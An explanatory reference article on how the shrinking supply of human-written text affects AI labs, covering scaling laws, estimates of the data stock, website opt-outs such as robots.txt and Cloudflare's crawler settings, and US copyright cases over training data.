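# How scarcity of human-generated data reshapes AI labs' incentives around privacy, consent and safety

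## Training data, and how scarce human writing has become

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text that people wrote. Their developers copy web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code in bulk, and training adjusts a model until it predicts that text well. The amount of text in a large training run has grown much faster than the supply of human writing, and the biggest developers have already used much of the text that is free to read online.

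A frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can still get more human data, but it has to use sources it could once ignore, such as paid archives, its own users' conversations, and the emails and code of other companies. Those sources have owners, and many of the sources contain details about private people. How much a lab will pay for them and how much legal risk it will accept depend on how short it is of ordinary text.

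### What each stage of training uses

A model processes text in units called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text.

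The usual score for this stage is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. One does the same for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

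L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

A lower loss is better. A loss of 1 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.5 means about 61%. Researchers compute the loss on held-out text, which they kept out of the training data.

Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, and some researchers think most of a model's ability comes from learning to do this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that a model's intelligence comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence.

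Post-training covers the later stages, which shape the pretrained model's behaviour. It uses far less human data than pretraining, and of a different kind. People write example answers and rate which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, the model attempts tasks and training pushes it towards the attempts that scored well. People supply the tasks and the means of scoring them, for instance mathematics problems with known answers or programming jobs with tests. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

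### The scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs.

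The original estimates of the exponents were 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from the original charts, fitted the formula again and got about 0.35 and 0.37. With the corrected b of 0.37, each doubling of the training text removes a little under a quarter of the remaining data penalty. Each successive doubling therefore reduces the penalty by a smaller amount, but requires twice as many new tokens as the one before.

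Computing power ties the two quantities together. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is

C = 6ND

A lab with a fixed compute budget C can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text. The loss is lowest when the parameter count N and the token count D make aA/N^a equal to bB/D^b. At that point, one per cent more text helps as much as one per cent more parameters. When a and b are nearly equal, as in the refit, the best N and D both grow roughly with the square root of C, so the ratio between them hardly changes. That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and practitioners call a model trained at this ratio compute-optimal.

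If a training run uses 5×10^26 operations and 20 tokens per parameter, its compute budget is C = 120N², where N is the number of parameters. That gives about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens, or roughly 31 trillion words.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the stock

The standard estimate of how much public human text exists comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. "Effective" means that the estimate excludes text too poor to train on and is adjusted upward because a lab can train on the same text several times.

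The estimate's history shows how much it depends on those adjustments. In 2022 the same group counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, assuming that good training data was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Later research found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than the curated collections, and because the web is so much bigger, this raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models tolerate repetition raised it by another factor of two to five, to between 100 and 250 trillion tokens. The expected date for using up the high-quality text moved from 2024 to 2028 because researchers learned that more of the existing text was usable, not because people had written much more. Further research could raise the estimate again.

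The group estimated demand by combining two projections. One extended the historical growth of training datasets, and the other used projected growth in computing power to work out how much text a compute-optimal model would need. Together they gave an 80% chance that a single model's training set would match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters. The formula C = 6ND gives 2.7×10^28 operations for that training run, 54 times the run in the example above. Villalobos and colleagues estimate 5×10^28 and expected the largest runs to reach that level in 2028. The difference between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty about the size of the stock. At this ratio, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a run would use up a stock of 100 trillion tokens at 3×10^27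 operations, and a stock of 1,000 trillion at 3×10^29.

Labs have a reason to reach the limit much sooner. A model with fewer parameters costs less every time someone uses it, so a company with many customers will often train a smaller model on far more text than the 20-to-1 ratio calls for. Researchers call this overtraining. If r is the number of tokens per parameter, then C = 6D²/r, and the consequences follow directly:

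| Tokens per parameter | Text needed for a run of 5×10^26 operations | Operations at which a run needs 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 41 trillion | 2.7×10^28 |
| 100 (overtrained 5 times) | 91 trillion | 5.4×10^27 |
| 200 (overtrained 10 times) | 129 trillion | 2.7×10^27 |
| 2,000 (overtrained 100 times) | 408 trillion | 2.7×10^26 |

Meta's Llama 3-70B, released in 2024, roughly matches the third row of the table. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that overtraining by a factor of up to 100 could make commercial sense, depending on how demand responds to better models. They projected that labs would use the full stock by 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100.

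Villalobos and colleagues expected progress to continue past that point, because a lab with a fixed body of text can keep adding parameters. This shrinks the second term of the scaling law and leaves the third unchanged. They estimated that the gains would be equivalent to up to two further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before leveling off. They expected progress beyond 2030 to need something new, and listed synthetic data (text that models write), other kinds of data such as video, and methods that learn more from each token.

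The estimate also excludes messages and other private data, on the grounds that they are "unlikely to be used at scale due to legal issues" and are split among competing platforms. This assumption depends more than any other in the estimate on what labs are willing to do. If public text runs short, labs will have a stronger incentive to get around those obstacles.

### What repeated text is worth

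A lab that has run out of new text can train on the old text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) tested the effect by training sets of models on the same total number of tokens while varying how much of the text was unique. Some models saw everything once, while others saw a small collection many times. The models with less unique text consistently ended with a higher loss.

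The pattern fits a simple rule: each pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) writes the total as a geometric series. If U is the number of unique tokens and each pass loses a share δ of its value, the effective amount of data is

D′ = U × (1 + (1−δ) + (1−δ)² + …)

with one term for each pass. Muennighoff and colleagues use a close approximation, in which R is the number of repeats after the first pass and R* is a constant:

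D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Their fit put R* at about 15.4, which means that each pass is worth about 6% less than the last. Four passes over a collection are worth 3.7 times its size in fresh text, so repeating text that many times is almost as good as using new text. Ten passes are worth 7.8 times the collection's size and forty about 15 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. With four passes, about 80 trillion unique tokens are worth as much as 300 trillion fresh ones.

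Even these figures may overstate the value of heavy repetition. In some runs, including those where models saw their data 44 times, the loss began to rise partway through training, and the models did worse than the formula predicted. The experiments were also small. The reported runs used tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, about a thousandth of what a frontier lab uses, and R* may not be the same at that larger scale. It may also depend on the type of model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reports that diffusion models, which learn to restore partly hidden text, got more out of repeated data than ordinary models, which read from left to right.

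### The forecast and the evidence of 2026

The window that Epoch AI gave for exhaustion opened in 2026. Some evidence against a shortage was published that May but dates from September 2024, when the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the technical design of the internet, held a workshop about letting websites refuse AI training. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026), also known as RFC 9969, describes at least one AI vendor as not much worried by such refusals, because "there are plenty of tokens available" even if many sites opt out. The remark was reasonable in 2024. Llama 3-70B, at some 200 tokens for each of its 70 billion parameters, had used about 14 trillion tokens, less than 5% of the estimated stock. The vendor was also speaking in front of many publishers, which gave it a reason to say it could do without their content.

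Better evidence arrived in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 onwards, on a fixed set of held-out code from the company's own software. Labs rarely disclose such data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the points. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, fell by roughly 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

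*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same pretraining loss, though they were released almost three years apart. This suggests that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the improvement was very large. A reader who looked only at the first three years might have concluded that data was running short.

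Under a scaling law with fixed constants, a lab that adds parameters and text at a steady rate should see slightly smaller gains each year. If gains suddenly increase, the cause must be a jump in compute, better data, a better method, or a measurement error.

The chart may be faulty. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss by itself, and Mowshowitz was not sure that the chart corrects for this. But that change came in 2024, so it cannot easily account for a bend in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted that, though he noted OpenAI's admission that the held-out set is small. Data from a rival, Anthropic, gives the chart some support. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with the company's own record, and the loss in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring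 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also falls over time.

If the bend is real, it may have a fairly ordinary cause. On the forum LessWrong, the user gw (2026) pointed out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, when the line bends, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied its accumulated improvements together and put its waiting chips to work in quick succession. gw presents this as the explanation that others have to beat, not as a certainty. It fits the dates well. If it is right, the flat years were an engineering failure and had little to do with a lack of text, and the steep months are partly a period of catching up that cannot continue at the same rate.

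It is harder to say how much of the gain came from data. The best attempt to separate data from method is a small experiment on older, public materials. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new data, using up to 10^19 operations per run. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent.

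Much of the factor of 12 came from sorting text that already existed, rather than from adding more. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that users of the forum Reddit had recommended. The 2025 collections started from copies of the whole web and used trained classifiers to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han give reasons why the result may not carry over to frontier models, which use tens of millions of times more compute. A small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with nearly everything. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a lab would have to repeat it dozens of times. And much of the value of better recipes lay in making very large runs possible, which a small-scale test cannot detect.

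Patel and Han mention in passing that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. If that is right, the last row of the table above applies, and a run of 5×10^26 operations would already need more text than the entire estimated stock. Labs doing such runs must be repeating text, generating it, or getting it from sources that Epoch AI did not count. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data but assume that labs use it widely. They see the dependence on data as a possible weakness, because "we're not generating more internet" and sorting a fixed collection can improve it only so much.

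Better training methods can also achieve more than the historical average suggests. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for around half a million dollars. Magic attributes this to algorithmic efficiency, but its charts plot loss against compute, so they cannot show whether the gain came from a better training procedure or a better choice of text. If compute falls by a factor of 50 at a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, the amount of text needed falls by a factor of about seven, so such gains also make the supply of text last longer.

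This limitation is worse in OpenAI's chart, because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka would like to see the chart plotted against training compute, and suspects that some of the gains come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. That possibility matters here because the test set is code, and a lab that trains on more code will score better on it whether or not it has found any new human prose.

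The evidence from 2026 shows that a lack of text has not halted pretraining. It is much weaker evidence on whether labs have used up the stock of public text, as Epoch AI forecast. The public web did not suddenly grow in early 2026, so new public writing is the least likely cause of the bend. More compute, better methods, and better-chosen or artificial text are all more plausible causes, and private data may have contributed. A lab can run short of new public text and still make fast progress if it has found a substitute.

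### Shortages that a count of words misses

Pretraining loss also reflects only part of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. A shortage of text would give them the same incentive.

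Reinforcement learning needs little text in total, but the human part of it is expensive. Someone has to set a task hard enough to teach the model something and decide what counts as success. For advanced chemistry or tax law, that means paying a specialist by the hour. The supply of specialists is not running out, so scarcity here means high prices, and a lab with more money can always buy more of their work.

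Private records are plentiful by comparison, but permission to train on them is scarce. Companies hold years of emails, chat messages, contracts and internal code, and AI companies hold their users' conversations. These records show how people do their work, including the drafts and mistakes that rarely reach a public web page. A company can quickly make its archive available for training by giving consent, although it may never have asked the employees and customers who appear in it.

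An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software as a person would. It can learn from step-by-step records of someone doing the same job, including what they clicked, what they looked up and what they tried next. Most work leaves no such record, so a lab that wants this data usually has to create it, either by recording people as they work or by logging what its own agents do for customers.

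The 300-trillion-token figure covers only one of several shortages, and the others have different remedies. Labs can pay experts to produce more work, get permission to use private archives, and create new data by recording what was not recorded before.

### When a lab uses a source

A simple accounting rule, this reference's own, helps to compare all these sources. A lab uses a source of data when

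V > P + K + X

V is the value of the source for training, P is its price, and K is the cost of cleaning it, which includes removing duplicates, rubbish and personal details. X is the expected legal and reputational loss, which is the chance of a lawsuit, fine or scandal multiplied by what it would cost. Labs do not decide everything this way, since some refuse a source on principle and none knows V or X precisely, but the rule is useful for showing where scarcity affects the decision.

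Scarcity raises V for every source that is not yet used up. While fresh public text is abundant, an archive of private emails is worth only what it adds beyond the next batch of free web pages. Once the free pages are gone, the alternative is another pass over old text, so the archive becomes more valuable. The scaling law gives a rough size for this effect. In a compute-optimal model, 1% more text helps as much as 1% more parameters. If a lab makes that model ten times larger without finding more text, the part of the loss due to limited model size shrinks by a factor of about 2.2, and 1% more text helps as much as about 2.2% more parameters. For a model a hundred times larger, the figure is about 5%. Extra parameters need chips and electricity, so a lab in that position should pay more for text. Villalobos and colleagues expected a data bottleneck to reverse the spending pattern of 2024,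 when labs spent far more on computing power than on data.

In a hypothetical example, an archive of workplace messages is worth $5 million to a lab. It would cost $2 million to buy and $1 million to clean, and the lab sees a 10% chance of a legal defeat costing $40 million, an expected loss of $4 million. The total expected cost is $7 million, so the lab doesn't buy the archive. If the lab's other sources run out and the archive's value rises to $8 million, the lab buys it, even though neither the law nor the risk to the people who wrote the messages has changed.

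## How websites refuse AI crawlers

AI labs collect text from the open web with crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy pages. Until 2023 most site owners didn't object, and the price P in the rule above was close to zero. Many owners now object, and they can refuse in ways ranging from a sentence in the site's legal terms to a login page. The mildest methods work only if the crawler's operator is willing to comply, while the firmest work regardless but can also turn away search engines, researchers and readers.

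### Terms of service and robots.txt

A site's terms of service are written in ordinary prose, so they can set almost any condition. An owner can permit search engines but forbid AI training, or allow academic but not commercial use. But most crawlers ignore such terms, as Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) note in *Consent in Crisis*, so the terms matter mainly as possible grounds for a lawsuit.

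Crawler software processes robots.txt, a plain text file dating from 1995 that site owners long used to keep crawlers from overloading their servers. The file lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should stay out of, but compliance is voluntary. To refuse OpenAI's training crawler, an owner writes `User-agent: GPTBot` and, on the next line, `Disallow: /`, where the slash stands for the whole site.

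Since robots.txt blocks crawlers by name, a website's owner has to know the name of every crawler they want to block. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler Anthropic runs.

Owners also have to refuse crawlers in robots.txt by name rather than by the purpose of the visit. This works for OpenAI, which collects training data with GPTBot and uses other crawlers for search and for pages that a user asks about. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, so an owner who disallows Googlebot also loses Google's search traffic. Google and Apple let owners refuse only training by disallowing Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that these names exist only for use in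 robots.txt and don't belong to real crawlers. Googlebot still copies the page, but Google promises not to train on it. The owner can't check whether Google keeps this promise, because the visit looks the same in the site's records either way.

Often the person who made a work cannot edit the robots.txt file that covers it. Nottingham and Krishnan note that the site's administrator controls the file, so a photographer who posts on a social platform depends on the platform's choice. If someone copies the photograph to another site, the first site's preference does not apply to the copy.

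Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. More than 97% wanted some way to block AI crawlers, though recruiting through artists' own networks may have favoured people with strong views. The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites, most of which used hosting services that do not let customers edit robots.txt. Squarespace, the most common host, offers a switch that disallows AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists there had turned it on.

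### Signals that separate search from training

Several newer schemes describe permitted uses instead of naming crawlers. One is a "noai" tag inside the page itself. The tag travels with the page, but software often strips this kind of information to make files smaller or protect privacy, and plain text has no place for it. Liu and colleagues found the tag on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024.

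Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, has had more success because it can add a signal to its customers' robots.txt files for them. Its format lets an owner write `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. A third field covers the use of pages as input to an AI system. Leaving a field out expresses no preference. In September 2025, more than 3.8 million domains used Cloudflare's managed robots.txt service to refuse training (Cloudflare, 2025).

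A website can signal that it allows search but not AI training, though the signal is only a request. More detailed conditions are technically hard to honor. Suppose an owner allows AI training but forbids military use. A general-purpose model applies all of its training to every task, so its developer cannot switch off one page's contribution for military tasks. Nottingham and Krishnan point out that the developer would have to leave the page out of training or train a separate model for each combination of conditions. Preferences also come too late for much of the web. Developers treat a page with no stated preference as available, including pages written before their authors had heard of language models.

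### Blocks and paywalls

A site can also stop a crawler from getting the page. Many sites do this through a reverse proxy, a service such as Cloudflare's that receives visitors' requests and passes them on to the site. The proxy identifies crawlers by their declared names, network addresses or technical traits of their software. It can then return an error, present a test that only a person should pass, or serve fake pages.

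A proxy can block crawlers that ignore robots.txt, but only if it recognises them. Liu and colleagues found that the proxies' lists of AI crawlers were incomplete. The blocks also could not stop training by Google, Meta or the data company Webz.io. The difficulty with Google is again that it uses the same crawler for search and training, so a proxy that blocks Googlebot to prevent training also blocks it for search.

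A paywall withholds text from everyone who has not paid or logged in. The site doesn't have to list the crawlers it wants to block, but it keeps out casual readers too. If it lets Googlebot in to index its articles, it gives them to a crawler that also gathers training data. Longpre and colleagues found paywalls on about a quarter of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to the training collections they studied, compared with 1.6% of a random sample.

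### How much text the refusals cover

The most detailed measurement is still the 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, who examined about 14,000 web domains behind three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. All three come from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's free archive of the web. The researchers took the 2,000 domains that contributed the most tokens to each collection (3,950 after removing overlaps) and added 10,000 random domains that appear in all three. They retrieved monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one of seven AI companies and archives from the whole site.

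Around 1% of the tokens in C4 were restricted in mid-2023. By April 2024, 5% were restricted, including at least 28% of those from C4's largest and best-maintained sources. Terms of service forbade crawling for 45% of C4, although this estimate is much less certain (plus or minus about 15 percentage points).

C4 consists of pages collected in April 2019, so developers already have this text. The percentages show how much of it a crawler that follows websites' rules could not collect again. They also indicate how much new writing on the same sites is off limits.

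By a rough estimate from the scaling law, with its exponent of 0.37, losing 5% of a developer's text raises the data penalty by about 2%. Obeying every site's terms would remove 45% of the text and raise the penalty by about 25%. The developer could make up the lost quantity by training twice on the remaining 55%, unless it was already repeating its text. This helps explain why one vendor could tell the 2024 workshop that it had plenty of tokens.

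But the formula treats all text alike, and some kinds of websites refuse crawlers more than others. Among the largest domains, nearly 45% of the text from news sites was restricted in April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. A crawler that followed the restrictions would collect less news and forum discussion and more text from shops and organisations' own websites. Repeating old pages would increase the amount of text but wouldn't add this year's news.

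Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2–4% of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025. Liu and colleagues found a slower trend among 40,455 consistently popular sites, which they followed until October 2024. After the first surge, the share of sites that disallowed at least one AI crawler rose only gradually, to 8–10%. Among the largest sites, it levelled off at 12–14% and then dipped. The two studies are hard to compare because one counts tokens and the other counts sites. Liu and colleagues also estimated that the software used in Longpre and colleagues' audit misread about 10% of robots.txt files, an error its makers have since corrected.

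Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that 17% of Cloudflare's customers block AI training and under 1% block search. Cloudflare had blocked training crawlers by default on new domains since July 2025, so some of the 17% may never have chosen to block them.

### Which crawlers comply

To test which AI crawlers obey robots.txt, Liu and colleagues set up their own websites, disallowed the crawlers and monitored visits. Many of the 24 crawlers on their list never visited, and they could determine whether a crawler complied for only eight. Seven did, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Common Crawl. The eighth, Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not.

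This is better than the artists in the survey expected, but the test covers only crawlers that identify themselves. An operator who intends to ignore a refusal has good reason to disguise the crawler as an ordinary browser.

Compliance was worse among assistant crawlers, which fetch pages in response to users' questions. Most did not comply, although OpenAI's did. Companies distinguish these visits from the collection of training data, but a page may still end up in the training data if a chatbot copies it into a conversation and the company later trains on its users' conversations.

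Legal pressure may improve compliance. Liu and colleagues noticed a second rise in refusals after August 2024, when the European Union's AI Act came into force. A draft code of practice under the Act required signatories to obey robots.txt if they wanted to rely on a copyright exception for data mining. Outsiders would still struggle to tell whether a company had kept its promise. The main complaint at the workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan summarise was that nobody could monitor compliance, and one participant said "robots.txt is broken and we broke it". Participants left audits and enforcement out of the first round of standards work.

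### Cloudflare's deadline of September 2026

More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, so its default settings can change the terms on which AI crawlers access a large part of the web. Cloudflare also sells the tools that block crawlers and runs the system that charges them for access, which gives it a commercial interest in websites refusing them.

In July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default on new domains unless they paid, and a marketplace called Pay Per Crawl let site owners charge for access. The default did not block crawlers that serve both search and training, and Cloudflare turned to those a year later. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker sorted AI crawlers into search crawlers, training crawlers, and agents that act for a user in real time. From 15 September 2026, new domains would by default admit search crawlers everywhere and block training crawlers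 and agents on pages with advertising. They reasoned that advertising is a sign that the owner wants a person to see the page. The plan also covered existing users of the free service who had not changed their settings, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*.

The July plan would have classified each crawler by everything it does. Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot all collect training data, so a customer who blocked training would have blocked them too and lost search visibility. Lee and Becker wanted the companies to run separate crawlers for search and training. Pressuring them this way was risky because websites would have lost visitors if the companies refused.

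Cloudflare softened its plan before the deadline. In August, Lee announced in *Say it once* that a shared crawler could keep its access to sites that refuse training if its operator met four conditions. The operator had to honour a no-training preference in robots.txt, let owners opt out of AI summaries, report which pages it had made available for training, and show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's search results. Cloudflare also changed the defaults so that new customers who said they earned money from advertising would start with training disallowed, and other new customers with no blocks.

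On 15 September Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presented the result as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose crawlers received the label "Accountable". Rijo sets out the four settings that a site can now choose for training:

| Setting | Training-only crawlers, such as those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI | Shared crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
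| Allow | Can enter | Can enter |
| Disallow AI Training | Cannot enter | Can enter for search; robots.txt asks them not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Cannot enter pages with ads | Cannot enter pages with ads, even for search |
| Block | Cannot enter | Cannot enter, even for search |

Cloudflare converted its customers' existing training blocks into the robots.txt rule against AI training, so the threatened mass blocking of Googlebot did not happen. Google and Apple already honour such refusals, as Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. Microsoft plans to support the rule from early 2027. Until then, site owners who want to refuse Microsoft have to put a NOARCHIVE tag in the page itself. Microsoft announced in September 2023 that it would keep pages with this tag in Bing's results but would not use them to train its generative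 models.

Cloudflare also changed its payment system. Under Pay Per Crawl, an AI company paid for access to pages, and Cloudflare could count the visits because they passed through its network. *Pay Per Use* (2026), which entered beta testing on 30 September, relies on AI companies to report when they use a publisher's content. Cloudflare then bills them and pays the publisher. This suits pages that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, but it would be hard to apply to training because nobody can trace a model's answer back to the pages behind it.

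### What refusal does to incentives

A developer that honours a website's refusal loses the page, but ignoring the refusal carries an expected legal and reputational loss. Scarcity makes the page more valuable without changing that expected loss, so each further refusal that compliant developers respect makes ignoring refusals more profitable. Lawsuits can change this by raising the expected loss, and so can blocks that work without the crawler operator's cooperation.

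Companies that disclose their crawlers are easier to refuse, because website owners can block a crawler by name in robots.txt only if its name is public. Longpre and colleagues found that in April 2024, robots.txt files barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text from C4's largest domains, but barred Meta's from only 4.1% and Cohere's from 4.9%. They suspect that many administrators did not know about the smaller developers' crawlers or could not keep their lists up to date.

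Cloudflare's settlement has a similar flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic run separate crawlers for training, as Cloudflare wanted, and a site that chooses Disallow AI Training blocks those crawlers. Google uses one crawler for both search and training, so the site can only ask Google not to train on its content. Lee and Becker had themselves warned in July that shared crawlers give established search companies an unfair advantage and give newcomers a reason to be evasive. The reporting conditions reduce that advantage but do not remove it.

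Publishers can also use refusal as a starting point for negotiating a license. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the sites that Liu and colleagues followed removed their restrictions on GPTBot, and many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI. Another 79 sites explicitly allowed GPTBot. Some of these also had deals, but others were shops looking for customers or popular right-wing misinformation sites. If careful publishers block crawlers while propagandists allow them, a crawler that respects these restrictions will collect less material, and its quality will be lower overall.

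Refusals aimed at AI developers also harm researchers and archives that did nothing to provoke them. Common Crawl does not train models, but AI developers use its archive, so site owners who want to refuse AI usually refuse Common Crawl too. Of the sites that restricted any organisation in the audit, 83% restricted Common Crawl, the same share that restricted Anthropic, and 32% restricted the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages for the public. Some owners disallow every crawler because keeping a list is too much work. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl. A frontier lab that loses access to it can run its own crawler or pay publishers, but few university groups can afford either.

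## Lawsuits over scraping and copying

A developer that copies text without permission pays nothing at the time, but the owner can sue years later. That risk gives free text an expected cost, which makes up most of X, the legal and reputational term in the rule V > P + K + X. For copyright claims, a simple estimate is

expected cost = p × d × n

where p is the chance of losing, d is the damages per work and n is the number of works in the case.

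US law can make d very large. A court can award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully, and the owner doesn't have to prove financial loss. But owners generally qualify only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the copying began. Book and newspaper publishers often register their works, but people who write blogs, reviews and forum posts almost never do, so a developer can copy their text at little legal risk.

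### What Anthropic paid for pirated books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, many of them duplicates or unregistered. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement covering about 482,000 of the books, or about $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees, according to *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (Associated Press, 2026). Authors and publishers had filed claims for 91% of those books.

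Statutory damages on 482,000 books would have been between $362 million and $72 billion. By the time Anthropic settled, it was almost certain to be found liable for the pirated copies, because Judge William Alsup had already rejected its main defence. A trial would mostly have decided the damages per book, and an average of $30,000 would have cost Anthropic $14.5 billion. Anthropic paid about four times the legal minimum to avoid the risk of a far larger award.

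Alsup's June 2025 ruling treated copies differently depending on what Anthropic did with them. He found that using books to train Claude was lawful, because the model learned from them to produce new text and the authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their work. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. He found this lawful too, because each scan replaced a copy the company owned.

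The pirated files were different because Anthropic kept them as a permanent library, including books it had decided not to train on. Alsup held that the defence for training did not cover building such a library, and that each pirated copy replaced one the company could have bought. The $3,100 per book therefore compensates for the download, not the training. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review either part of the ruling.

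If an average book has 100,000 words, the 482,000 books contain about 64 billion tokens, so Anthropic paid a little over two cents per token. At that rate, the 41 trillion tokens needed for a compute-optimal training run of 5×10^26 operations would cost about $960 billion. A developer that expected to pay damages at that rate for all its text could not afford to train.

### How courts have applied the four fair use factors

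Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The Copyright Act gives judges four factors to weigh. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, lists them as the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. On the first factor, courts often ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose or character.

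Three rulings on AI training have applied the factors as follows:

| Factor | Bartz (copies used for training) | Kadrey v. Meta | Thomson Reuters v. Ross, on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours developer | Favours developer | Favours owner |
| Nature of the work | Favours owner | Favours owner | Slightly favours developer |
| Amount copied | Favours developer | Favours developer | Favours owner |
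| Effect on the market | Favours developer | Favours developer, for lack of evidence | Favours owner |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

In *Kadrey*, decided two days after *Bartz*, a group of authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that in many circumstances such training would be illegal. He was concerned about what is now called market dilution. A model trained on novels can cheaply produce large numbers of new ones, which could take sales from human novelists even without copying their sentences. The authors lost because they presented no meaningful evidence that this was happening to their books.

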